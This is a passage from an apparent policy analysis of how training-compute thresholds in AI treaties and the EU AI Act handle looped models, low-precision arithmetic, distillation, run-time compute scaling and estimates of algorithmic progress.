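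The rule of six also fails when a developer skips backward passes. In the experiments, skipping them saved about 30 per cent of the training FLOP. If the invented model skips them for four of its eight loops, each stored parameter takes 32 operations per token instead of 48, and the total falls from 2.2 × 10^24 to 1.4 × 10^24. If it keeps only the last backward pass, the total is 9.0 × 10^23, just under the limit. The resulting model would probably be worse, since Schwethelm and colleagues found that the loop learned poorly when the backward pass covered only one of two repetitions.

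A larger experiment was more favourable to looping. *Loop the Loopies!* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared a sparse, looped model with an ordinary sparse model. The looped model had 20 billion parameters, 2 billion of them active, and made two passes through each layer. The ordinary model had 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. The looped model's average score on eight tests, mostly of knowledge and common sense, was lower at first but overtook the ordinary model's after about 600 billion training tokens.

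The two models took the same time to train, but the researchers estimate that the looped model performed 1.42 times as many operations. It stored fewer layers, which freed memory, so each chip could process twice as much text at once and spent less time idle. A treaty that measured training in FLOP would record 42 per cent more for the looped model, while one that measured it in chip-hours would record the same amount for both.

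Researchers have not settled whether looping helps more with reasoning than with predicting text. Schwethelm and colleagues cite earlier comparisons at equal compute in which looped models did worse on factual knowledge but as well or better on reasoning. Their own models showed no consistent difference on mathematical word problems, perhaps because the models were too small. Some looped models can also repeat the loop more times when answering a hard question, and counts of training compute do not include this extra computation.

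Small networks trained on puzzles can outperform some much larger models at solving them. The Tiny Recursive Model, which Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau published in 2025, has about 7 million parameters, a ten-thousandth of the invented dense model's 70 billion. It solved about 45 per cent of the abstract visual puzzles in the first version of the ARC-AGI test and about 8 per cent in the harder second version, better than several large language models of the time. But it needs separate training for each kind of puzzle, such as Sudoku or mazes, and it cannot write text or computer code. A treaty about general-purpose systems could leave out such networks, but if a treaty aimed to prevent a particular narrow skill, inspectors could not assume that a small model lacks it.

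### Low-precision arithmetic

Shorter numbers speed up training with little loss of quality. Erben and colleagues report that, for the same number of operations, a model trained with 32-bit numbers is only slightly better than one trained with 16-bit numbers. They would therefore count all operations equally, as the European Commission does. Scher and colleagues count the operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. The table shows how 10^24 operations would count under each rule, assuming that the equivalent is proportional to the number of bits.

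| Format | EU guidelines | Draft treaty | Weighting by bits alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 10^24 | 10^24 | 5 × 10^23 |
| 16-bit | 10^24 | 10^24 | 10^24 |
| 32-bit | 10^24 | 2 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^24 |

Weighting operations only by their bit length, as American export controls do for chips, would let a developer halve its total by switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, probably without making the model much worse. The draft treaty removes the incentive to do so.

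More extreme methods make it unclear what to count. BitNet, a design that reduces parameters to a single bit during training, replaces most multiplications with additions. Erben and colleagues suggest that the six in the formula could then fall as low as 0.16, which they obtained by dividing six by the ratio of the energy the two kinds of arithmetic use. The lower factor therefore measures electricity rather than operations, and they describe it as an estimate for inference, whereas the six applies to training. Using 0.16 would reduce the invented dense model's count from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP, with the same number of parameters and the same amount of training text.

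The AI Act sets its threshold in floating-point operations, so a literal reading leaves out arithmetic on whole numbers. The draft treaty's definition avoids this problem by referring to "mathematical operations".

### Analogue and spiking chips

On some experimental hardware, "operation" has no agreed meaning. An analogue chip can store each parameter as the electrical conductance of a component in a grid. When the chip applies voltages to the rows, the current through each component equals the voltage times the conductance, and the currents in each column add up. A grid of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns does in one physical step what takes a digital chip about two million multiplications and additions. An inspector could justify recording one operation or two million. Electrical noise also makes the result less exact, so its precision isn't a fixed number of bits.

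Spiking, or neuromorphic, chips imitate nerve cells, which send a pulse only when their combined input passes a threshold. Engineers often count the arrival of one pulse at one connection as an operation. If 1,000 units each connect to 1,000 others, the chip performs 50,000 operations when 5 per cent of the units fire and none when no unit fires. An ordinary digital layer of the same size performs about two million operations in either case.

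For analogue and spiking systems, negotiators could count the operations a digital chip would need to produce the same result. This is simple for an analogue grid, because its size determines the number. A spiking network has no standard digital counterpart, so the parties would have to choose one. The problem is not yet pressing, because developers train the leading models on digital chips. Scher and colleagues accept that their proposed treaty would need updating if a new approach to AI relied less on today's chips, and that enforcement might become much harder.

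### Which operations count as training

Even for a dense model on ordinary chips, the total operation count depends on which operations the rule includes. The European Commission keeps the AI Act's broad definition as a general rule but lists exceptions. Erben and colleagues proposed a narrower test, which would include a computation if it directly changes the final model's parameters or produces training material that depends on the model's current state.

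Recomputation is one of the Commission's exceptions. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, but developers often discard some of them to save memory and recalculate them later. Recalculating all of them raises the formula's factor from six to eight operations per parameter. A counter on the chip would include this work, so a run estimated at 8 × 10^24 FLOP with the formula could measure 1.07 × 10^25, above the EU threshold.

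The Commission also leaves out failed experiments and research from which only the developer's staff learn. The draft treaty applies its limit to each training run. It counts a large search for the best training settings as a run if the search changes a model's parameters, but it does not add up separate experiments. Under either rule, a developer could use far more computation than the limit to find a better method, then use that method in a run that complies.

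Generating synthetic data, which is training material produced by a model, can take much of the computation used to develop an AI system. For Microsoft's phi-4, it took about a quarter as much computation as pre-training, according to Epoch AI. In AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned Go by playing against itself, producing each move took about 540 times as much computation as training on it, so a count that left out the self-play games would have missed more than 99 per cent of the total.

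The Commission counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, including samples the developer rejects, unless the data are publicly accessible. This gives developers an odd incentive to publish their synthetic data. Suppose a model with 32 billion active parameters generates 10 trillion tokens, and the developer keeps the best trillion. At two operations per parameter for each token, the generation takes 6.4 × 10^23 FLOP. The developer must count all of it if the data stay private, but could arguably leave it out after publishing them. Erben and colleagues would exclude the compute for any synthetic data that other developers could reuse, though they acknowledge that the AI Act's preamble suggests including it.

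If a developer merges existing models or starts from one, the Commission adds the compute used to train them. Erben and colleagues point out that this can exaggerate the new model's capability. For example, ten models trained with 10^25 FLOP each and combined into one sparse model would count as 10^26 FLOP, though the result may be little better than its parts. They recommend counting only the largest model's compute in that case, but acknowledge that a developer could use this rule to hide compute.

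The draft treaty does not count the compute already used to train models that predate it, and applies only its post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP to them. Its articles on definitions and training do not specify whether the compute from several post-training runs on one model is added together toward that limit. Inspectors would at least know about these runs, since they must approve every run above 10^22 FLOP. The protocol to the nuclear test treaty closed a similar gap by adding together explosions that were close in time and place.

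A small stage of training can also have a large effect. Epoch AI gives the example of DeepSeek's R1-Zero, whose score on a mathematics competition rose from 10 to 71 per cent through reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. That stage used about a sixth of the combined compute for pre-training and reinforcement learning. Erben and colleagues would not require developers to track in detail any techniques that together use less than 20 per cent of total compute, unless the regulator asks for it. Under that rule, DeepSeek could have left the reinforcement learning out of its detailed accounts.

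### Distillation

The largest omission is distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. The student can learn from the text the teacher writes or from the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token, which contain more information than the correct token alone. Epoch AI cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance with 40 per cent fewer parameters and 3 per cent of the training compute.

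Suppose a dense teacher model with 400 billion parameters has trained on 15 trillion tokens. A student model with 8 billion parameters then trains on the same number of tokens, and the teacher supplies its predicted probabilities for each one.

| What the rule includes | Total for the student (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| The student's own training | 7.2 × 10^23 |
| The student's training and the teacher's outputs | 1.3 × 10^25 |
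| Both of these and the teacher's training | 4.9 × 10^25 |

The student is either below a limit of 10^24 FLOP or far above it, depending on the rule. The European Commission does not count the compute used to train the teacher. Its general rule seems to count the compute used to generate the teacher's outputs, as Erben and colleagues recommended, at least when the developer does not publish them. Counting the teacher's training would also have a drawback, because a hundred students of one teacher would each be assigned the full 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, however little they learned from it.

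The draft treaty is more exposed to this problem because it leaves existing models in use. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models already exceeded 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025, and each could serve as a teacher. The articles on definitions and training set no rule for counting a teacher's compute. They rely instead on the list of approved techniques, which covers methods of generating data, and on inspectors' access to the training data and code of any run above 10^22 FLOP.

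The next table compares the two sets of rules.

| Item | European Commission | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputed results | left out | no exception |
| Failed experiments | left out | each run counted separately |
| Private synthetic data | included, with rejected samples | no counting rule; technique needs approval |
| Earlier training of an existing model | included | left out for models older than the treaty |
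| Teacher's training | left out | no counting rule |

Every exemption from the count makes a declaration harder to check. A hardware count covers everything the chips did, but, as Erben and colleagues note, it cannot separate an exempt technique's operations from the rest. To do that, an inspector needs details of the model and its data that developers regard as more sensitive than chip records. Ansari (2026) found in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the EU, the United States and Britain had no independent way to verify reported training compute, or to tell whether a developer had used distillation to stay below a threshold. Domestic regulators can at least demand documents from their own companies. Treaty partners would do better with a rule that counts nearly everything the chips do and a limit high enough to allow for it.

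## How much capability can extra computation at run time add?

A limit on training compute does not restrict how much computation a permitted model uses after training. Letting the model compute for longer on each problem often improves its results, even though its parameters stay the same. A treaty that uses training compute as a proxy for capability has to allow for this improvement, and inspectors who test finished models have to decide how long to let them run on each problem.

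### Longer reasoning, more attempts, more agents

The simplest method is to let the model write more before it answers. Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in late 2024 with o1, write out intermediate steps, detect some of their mistakes and try again. According to Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, models gained little from longer reasoning until developers used reinforcement learning to make it productive. Even then, the gains eventually stop. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents (models that use tools over many steps) that had to keep working until they reached a set budget. Most improved at first, then levelled off or got worse. One likely reason is that the model keeps rereading its earlier text, including its mistakes.

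A user can also run the model many times and keep the best answer. If each attempt succeeds with probability r, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of b attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − r)^b

as *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) sets out. With r at 10 per cent, ten attempts give a 65 per cent chance of success, and the next ten raise it only to 88 per cent. If r is zero, no number of attempts helps. Someone also has to recognise the right answer, which a computer can do for a program or a formal proof but not for most strategic advice.

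Several agents can also divide a task. This saves time, but some steps have to wait for others, and each agent spends tokens reading what the rest have done.

### A curve instead of a score

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much capability a larger run-time compute budget adds. The researchers, most of them at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), ran six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five tests and let the models submit answers repeatedly. The table gives the average gain compared with the budgets evaluators normally use.

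| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Extended budget (tokens) | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
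| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure is based on only twelve problems and varied widely between models. The small gain on TerminalBench is weak evidence of a ceiling, because the budget rose by less than half and all six models were still improving when it ran out. On HealthBench, by contrast, a budget more than 600 times as large barely improved scores.

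How a model used its budget also mattered. When the researchers split the budget for Humanity's Last Exam into ten separate attempts, the share of questions with at least one right answer rose from 42 to 61 per cent. On FrontierMath the same change added only three points, and the three newest models did worse. Telling a model whether each answer was right also helped on some tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting answers added 25 points with this feedback and 9 without it.

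Estimates of how long a task a model can complete depend on its token budget. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the leading models, when given 2.5 million tokens per task, had an 80 per cent chance of completing hacking tasks that take a skilled person about two hours. With 50 million tokens, they had the same chance of completing tasks that take about 14 hours. A single score therefore measures what a given set of weights can do at only one budget.

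### Ord's argument against training thresholds

The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, argues that this weakens any rule based on training compute. He gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that uses 10,000 times more inference compute and performs like one trained with 10^27. An earlier version of the essay, Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), contains the rule of thumb behind the example:

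effective orders of magnitude = orders of training compute + 0.7 × extra orders of inference compute

For Ord's model, this gives 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8. The earlier version said inference scaling was "breaking" the strategy of compute thresholds, while the later one says it may "complicate" it.

Ord distinguishes computation used in deployment, which improves the answer to one request, from computation used during development, which produces training data for the next model. If amplifying a model in deployment takes 100 times as much computation per answer, the same chips can handle only a hundredth as many tasks. But a government that wants help with a few weapons problems can use a very large multiple on each. It also doesn't need one enormous data centre, since separate sites can answer separate requests.

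Adding inference compute to the threshold would be complicated, because the total would then depend on what each user did with the model. Existing thresholds, according to the earlier version, "regulate dangerous objects, not dangerous uses of objects". Ord instead suggests a second, lower threshold for models trained by their developers to benefit from long reasoning, though he concedes that this would make the line less clear.

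### The exchange rate between training and running

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), a fellowship project at MIRI, checks Ord's argument against public data. It combines test results from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. Ruiloba Portilla sorted the results of four tests into bands by training compute and by the number of tokens used, then averaged the ten best scores in each band.

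On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to score 70 per cent, while models trained with ten times as much computation needed 111,300. These appear to be totals for the whole test, so if each model answered every question once, the first group used about 8,100 tokens per question and the second about 560.

Ruiloba Portilla concludes that reducing training compute by one order of magnitude requires about 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference compute, and cites this comparison as the source. But 1.6 million is only 14 times 111,300, which is 1.16 orders, and 1.4 orders would be a factor of 25. Both values fall within the range of one to two orders that Villalobos and Atkinson of Epoch AI estimated in 2023. The comparison is also between different models. A recent model trained with little compute may have benefited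 from better methods than an older one trained with more, which would make the required increase in inference compute look smaller than it is.

Two models that OpenAI released on the same day avoid most of this problem. Training gpt-oss-20b took about 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP and training gpt-oss-120b took about nine times as much, so the 10^24 FLOP threshold in MIRI's proposed ban falls between them. The larger model scored higher at every token budget. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it also gained about five times as much as the smaller one for the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which simulates customer service, the smaller model gained more. Each rate of gain is estimated from only two settings, low and high reasoning effort.

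In every period that Ruiloba Portilla examined, scores rose more slowly as models used more tokens, and eventually levelled off. Later models could usually use more tokens before their scores levelled off. The data cover mostly science and mathematics, exclude methods that make repeated attempts and select among them, and are too sparse to show whether the exchange rate is changing.

If 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference compute can replace one order of training compute, each order of inference is worth 0.71 orders of training, almost exactly Ord's 0.7. The two sources disagree about how far this rate holds. Ord's example requires the gains to continue over four orders of magnitude, while Epoch AI's *Train Once, Deploy Many* describes the usable range as limited, often to a few orders.

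### A model below the limit

On a chart with training compute along the bottom and tokens per answer up the side, both in powers of ten, the combinations that produce the same score form a roughly L-shaped curve. The curve is almost vertical at the left, because a model with too little training cannot reach the score with any number of tokens. It is almost flat at the right, because a long task requires a minimum number of steps however well trained the model is. Between these ends, the curve falls by roughly 1.2 to 1.4 orders of magnitude in tokens for each order of magnitude in training compute.

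Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, which is within a limit of 10^24. Training a model with 80 billion parameters on the same text takes 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which exceeds the limit. Suppose the larger model needs 10,000 tokens to solve a problem on the sloping part of the curve. The table counts two operations per parameter for each token.

| Model | Training FLOP | Tokens per answer | FLOP per answer |
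|---|---|---|---|
| 80 billion parameters | 7.2 × 10^24 | 10,000 | 1.6 × 10^15 |
| 8 billion, at 1.16 orders | 7.2 × 10^23 | 144,000 | 2.3 × 10^15 |
| 8 billion, at 1.4 orders | 7.2 × 10^23 | 251,000 | 4.0 × 10^15 |

The permitted model writes 14 to 25 times as many tokens but performs only 1.4 to 2.5 times as many operations, because each of its tokens takes a tenth as many. Counting tokens therefore makes evasion look much more demanding than counting operations (FLOP) does. The ratio of operations depends on how much of the larger model's extra training compute went into parameters and how much into training text. If the larger model had 25 billion parameters and more training text, the permitted model would need 4.5 to 8 times as many operations. These figures also omit the operations that relate tokens to each other, which could exceed all the others combined in a single chain of 251,000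 tokens. Using several shorter attempts instead would avoid much of that extra computation.

At 8 bits per parameter, a single H100 could at best produce those 251,000 tokens in about ten minutes. A party could therefore match the forbidden model on a few problems with hardware far below any proposed monitoring threshold, if the problems lie on the sloping part of the curve.

Defenders of training thresholds reply that the best performance still requires a great deal of training. Ruiloba Portilla's data support this, and Ord accepts that the most capable systems will probably remain those with large amounts of compute, since they can also reason for longer. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) adds that further reinforcement learning has enabled models to do tasks that were previously impossible with any amount of run-time computation. These arguments suggest that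 the strongest system will be above the training limit, but they don't show that systems below it are safe. If a model trained with 10^25 FLOP would be dangerous in ordinary use, and running a model for longer can make up for a tenfold reduction in training compute, the ban has to start at 10^24 FLOP.

### Evidence from long agent runs

The size of that safety margin depends on how long agents keep improving. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) gave four coding agents up to 100 million tokens on each of 14 open-ended problems, such as packing shapes or speeding up a program. Every attempt received a numerical score, so they could track progress within a run.

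The agents were compared with a simple alternative, which is to start afresh each time and keep the best result. If one person makes ten such attempts and another makes one, the best of the eleven is equally likely to be any of them, so the first person wins with probability 10/11. On the Elo scale used in chess, odds of ten to one correspond to 400 points. Starting afresh therefore gains 400 points for every tenfold increase in budget, whatever the problem.

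Several agents initially gained faster than this. At the largest budgets, all four were still improving in the pooled results, but more slowly. Liu and colleagues suggest that an agent commits early to an approach that becomes increasingly hard to abandon. In one packing problem, continuing a session stopped being an advantage at 38 million tokens. Three sessions that shared 100 million tokens scored 264 points higher than one long session, equivalent to winning 82 per cent of comparisons, and 355 points higher than ten short sessions.

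Other tasks favour a single long run. *Infrathon* (2026) gave agents equal GPU-hours to optimise AI software and found that one long run beat several short ones in nine of twelve comparisons. OpenAI's Astra did better with the long run on all six tasks, but Anthropic's Claude did so on only three. A test that allowed only one arrangement could therefore rank these two systems wrongly. In simulated attacks on computer networks, AISI found that going from 10 million to 100 million tokens brought gains of up to 59 per cent, with no plateau. Extra computation seems to help most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running a program, so evidence from science quizzes may understate how much it helps with hacking.

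### Running one model to train the next

Developers can make the improvement from extra run-time computation permanent by using that computation during development. They run a model at length, keep its best answers, train a new model to produce similar ones directly, and then repeat the process with the new model. Ord calls this iterated distillation and amplification, and his main example is the Go program AlphaGo Zero. The final program had an Elo rating of 5,185 when it searched through possible moves. Without any search, it still reached 3,055, the level of a professional player.

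When Ord wrote in October 2025, it was unclear whether this works as well for general language models. He had not seen a laboratory do it successfully, and thought the process might level off quickly. Ruiloba Portilla finds only conditions that would favour it, such as smaller models and a sharp fall in the cost of running them.

A test at a modest budget would detect the ability of a model trained on generated data, but a count of training compute could miss much of the work behind it. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues caps post-training at 10^23 FLOP, enough to train an 8-billion-parameter model on about 2 trillion new tokens. If the developer generates ten times that many tokens and keeps the best tenth, the generation takes 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP, more than three times the limit. The draft has no rule for counting this compute, and inspectors who watch only for training might overlook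 it. Ansari notes that monitoring can currently distinguish training from inference by patterns of chip activity, but that the two may become harder to separate.

### Declaring a run-time budget

*The Inference Gap*, presented by Caparelli Piochi at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, proposed three additions to rules such as the EU's. Developers would declare the largest reasoning budget a user can set for one call to the model, evaluators would test for dangerous capabilities at that budget, and providers would keep full records of the model's reasoning in high-risk uses. Auditors could check the declared budget against signed technical specifications and logs.

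The paper's main example is DeepSeek-R1, which matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1 after about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP of training. This is evidence against the EU's threshold but not against MIRI's lower one. Because OpenAI has not published o1's training compute, it is impossible to say how much of R1's performance came from longer reasoning and how much from better training.

A limit on tokens per call also doesn't limit the total. An agent allowed 100,000 tokens per call can use 50 million by making 500 calls. Caparelli Piochi acknowledges that agents make the problem worse and that the declaration suits providers who control their own servers. For models that anyone can download, developers could only publish the information.

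Limits on running models would be harder to enforce between rival states. Ansari (2026) assessed twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict the running of models in *Beyond Training*. Fifteen build on technology in commercial use, but none is adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself. A treaty would therefore do better to assume that each party will run its models for as long as that remains useful.

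### The budget for a treaty test

Goemans and colleagues say developers increasingly ask what an actor with given resources could get out of a model in a given time. For a treaty, that actor is a government. Sixteen H100s, the threshold for monitoring under MIRI's proposal, could produce about 250 billion tokens in a month with the 8-billion-parameter model, even at a tenth of their peak speed. AISI's largest tests use around 100 million tokens per attempt. Inspectors cannot match the government's budget on every task, so they need to find out whether the curve of performance against computation has flattened.

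The computation budget for each attempt should be set in FLOP. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) recommends measuring total tokens rather than elapsed time, because several agents can use more computation than one in the same period. But computation per token varies between architectures, and a looped model performs more operations per token than a standard model with the same number of stored parameters. A budget of 10^19 FLOP per attempt, shared by all the agents working on it, would allow the 8-billion-parameter model about 600 million tokens and the 80-billion-parameter model about 60 million. With 100 tasks and five attempts at each, the whole test would use up to 5 × 10^21 FLOP, or half a per cent of a 10^24 FLOP training run.

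The test rules would also have to allow both one long run and several shorter ones, and specify the tools and feedback available. McFadyen and colleagues call a curve nearly flat if its slope at the end of the test is less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. Inspectors could adopt a similar rule and treat the final score on any steeper curve as a minimum. Shorter tests could help them choose which models to examine fully. Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, could distinguish successive generations of models using 20 runs of at most a million tokens each, but found it hard to predict which new tasks a new model could do.

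The chosen token budget would limit newer models less than older ones. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to reach 27 per cent on FrontierMath in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to reach the same score that December. Parties could keep one budget fixed to compare models from different years, but they would need to keep raising the upper budget as new models became able to use more tokens.

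## Can operation counts be corrected for better algorithms?

Because training methods keep improving, a fixed FLOP limit allows more capable models every year. The parties to a treaty could correct for this by multiplying the FLOP count by a factor for the quality of the training method. They would have to agree on how much better one method is than another, and published estimates differ widely.

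### Effective compute

Researchers call the factor the compute-equivalent gain. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, define it as a function f. If an old method needs C operations to reach some level of performance, then

operations needed with the new method = C / f(C)

The method includes every choice except the amount of compute, such as the network's design and how the developer divides the budget between parameters and text. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also counts better training data as part of the method.

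Effective compute comes from rearranging the definition:

effective compute = FLOP performed × compute-equivalent gain

Effective compute is the number of operations the old method would have needed for the same result. If a party trains a model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP and its method has a gain of 4, the effective compute is 2 × 10^24. That is twice a limit of 10^24, even though the raw count is below the limit. Inspectors could instead adjust the limit. If negotiators set a limit L for the old method, the equivalent limit for the new one is L / f(L), where f(L) is the gain at that limit, or 2.5 × 10^23 in this example.

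On a chart of capability against training compute, with compute on a logarithmic scale, each method appears as a line. A better method's line lies further to the left because the method needs less compute to reach the same capability. Most estimates assume that the lines are parallel, which means that each method's gain is the same at every scale and can be given as one number. Epoch AI notes that this definition of the gain works badly for distilled models, because much of their apparent gain comes from a larger, previously trained model.

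AI companies used effective compute in their first safety policies. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for new tests of dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase, and OpenAI's 2023 framework called for them after every doubling. In late 2026, senior scientists at both companies were discussing other measures for pacing, the deliberate slowing of frontier development. Pachocki (2026) proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers compare pretraining loss. Kaplan (2026) replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing Anthropic's loss curve but listing three drawbacks of basing a limit on loss.

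### A limit that has to keep falling

Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year. After t years, a developer who stays within a limit L can match a model that would have taken L × g^t operations at the start. To hold capability fixed, the parties would have to lower the limit to L / g^t.

With g at 3 and a limit of 10^24 FLOP, after three years developers could train models that used to take 2.7 × 10^25. Keeping the limit as strict as it was at the start would require lowering it to 3.7 × 10^22. Some of the erosion would happen before the treaty took effect. MIRI imagines its draft taking effect in one to two years. At the same rate, 10^24 FLOP would by then achieve what takes 3 to 9 × 10^24 today.

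A lower limit is also harder to enforce. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year for three years, the sixteen H100s that the draft would leave unmonitored could match a 10^24 FLOP model in about ten weeks instead of five years. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, expects that governments would have to lower the threshold and monitor ever smaller clusters. This approach would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model. Barnett considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, and thinks that restraining AI for more than a few months would probably require some restrictions on research.

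### How fast methods improve

Most estimates of g come from data on published models. Researchers either fit a formula relating performance to training compute and release date, or pick a level of performance and track how the least compute used to reach it has changed over time.

The best-known estimate, made in 2024 by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, is that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. They fitted a formula to language models from that period, assuming that all developers had equally good methods at any one time. Parker Whitfill objected that some developers are ahead of others and that this could bias the result in either direction. Ho, writing for Epoch AI, calls the objection potentially "devastating" and accepts that the true rate of improvement could be up to nine times slower. Taken literally,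 that would mean compute needs halve every six years instead of every eight months.

A later estimate uses test results. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined many tests into one capability score and related it to training compute:

capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

Here k is the increase in capability that extra compute brings, and b represents the quality of the method. The researchers estimated k from families of Llama models, each trained with one recipe, and got an average of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly gain is therefore e^(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6. Because k is in the exponent, small changes in it change the gain a lot. The Llama 2 family alone gives a gain of 4 and the Llama 3.1 family gives 20, and the researchers put the range at 1 to 50. The central estimate rises to 9 if they follow the models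 with the best methods of their time instead of the most capable models.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how quickly developers reduce the compute needed to match a capability level that others have already reached. For each level, it draws a line through the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The median rate across these lines is a 16-fold reduction a year, and an average weighted by the analyst's judgement is about 60-fold. Its overall estimate for the next year is 20-fold, with an 80 per cent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

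Trend lines for algorithmic progress often rest on a handful of models. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 5^12, or about 244 million-fold, in a year. Epoch AI's best guess is a tenfold gain a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50.

Two estimates from autumn 2026 are lower. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained new models with the published recipes and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, the newest text cut the compute needed for a given test score by a factor of 12, and the newest recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7. Together they cut it by a factor of only 1.57 a year, or about 15 over six years, although the separate factors multiply to 44. Patel and Han warn that some improvements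 may help only at larger scales, and they did not study synthetic data.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pools four estimates and gets a gain of about 2.5-fold a year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. The paper is about how many automated researchers a fixed stock of chips could support, so it puts most emphasis on an estimate of the compute needed to run a model. The pooled figure is therefore a better guide to run-time budgets than to a training limit. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists the 2024 estimate beside a guess of fourfold by Anthropic's chief executive and a threefold figure from an analysis of prices. Their apparent agreement calls for the same caution, because the threefold figure also concerns running costs.

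The table applies the estimates to a limit of 10^24 FLOP.

| Estimate | Gain per year | What 10^24 FLOP matches after three years | Limit that holds capability fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.57 | 3.9 × 10^24 | 2.6 × 10^23 |
| Tadepalli (mainly running costs) | 2.5 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 6.4 × 10^22 |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 3 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^22 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 6 | 2.2 × 10^26 | 4.6 × 10^21 |
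| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 | 10^27 | 10^21 |
| MIRI, overall expectation | 20 | 8 × 10^27 | 1.3 × 10^20 |
| MIRI, highest estimate | 60 | 2.2 × 10^29 | 4.6 × 10^18 |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that the largest training runs had probably passed 10^26 FLOP. The last three rows therefore go beyond anything developers were known to have trained at that time, and a rate measured by catching up with existing models may not hold there. But a treaty would run into trouble much earlier. The limit would have to fall to 10^22, the level at which the draft begins monitoring, within two years at tenfold a year, or in a little over four years at threefold.

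None of the estimates covers post-training well, because developers publish little about how much compute it uses. Epoch AI lists estimates of 5 to 30 for individual post-training techniques and about 10 for the first reasoning models. Most of the training estimates also predate early 2026, when OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall about seven times faster, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026).

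### Experiments on small models

The 2024 estimate implies a total gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for this gain by adding up the contributions of known inventions.

They began with a transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, with only 3.6 million parameters. They swapped one component at a time for an older version and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3. The largest gain, a factor of 1.87, came from rescaling the numbers inside the network before each layer's computation instead of after it. A better rule for adjusting the parameters gave a factor of 1.67, and a newer way of representing word order gave 1.44. Changing the schedule for the size of the adjustments had almost no effect.

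The combined effect of these improvements was smaller than the product of their separate gains. When the researchers undid four improvements at once, the model needed 1.33 times as much compute, although multiplying the separate results predicted 3.55 times. They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, an older design that reads text one token after another. The transformer's total gain was 7.9-fold, while the separate gains predicted 21.7-fold. The researchers suggest that a Model T engine might similarly perform worse in a modern car than in a Model T, because the other parts don't fit it. Replacing one part therefore exaggerates how much that part contributed.

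Next, they trained models of different sizes, from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to each design:

loss = 1.9 + A / C^α

The 1.9 is the loss that would remain however much compute a developer used. The exponent α determines how quickly the rest of the loss shrinks as compute grows. It was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.089 for a version with the older components, so improvements since 2017 reduced the compute needed by almost the same factor at every scale. For the LSTM, α was 0.067, so the transformer's advantage widened with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a loss of 5.3 and 29 times as much to reach 4.4.

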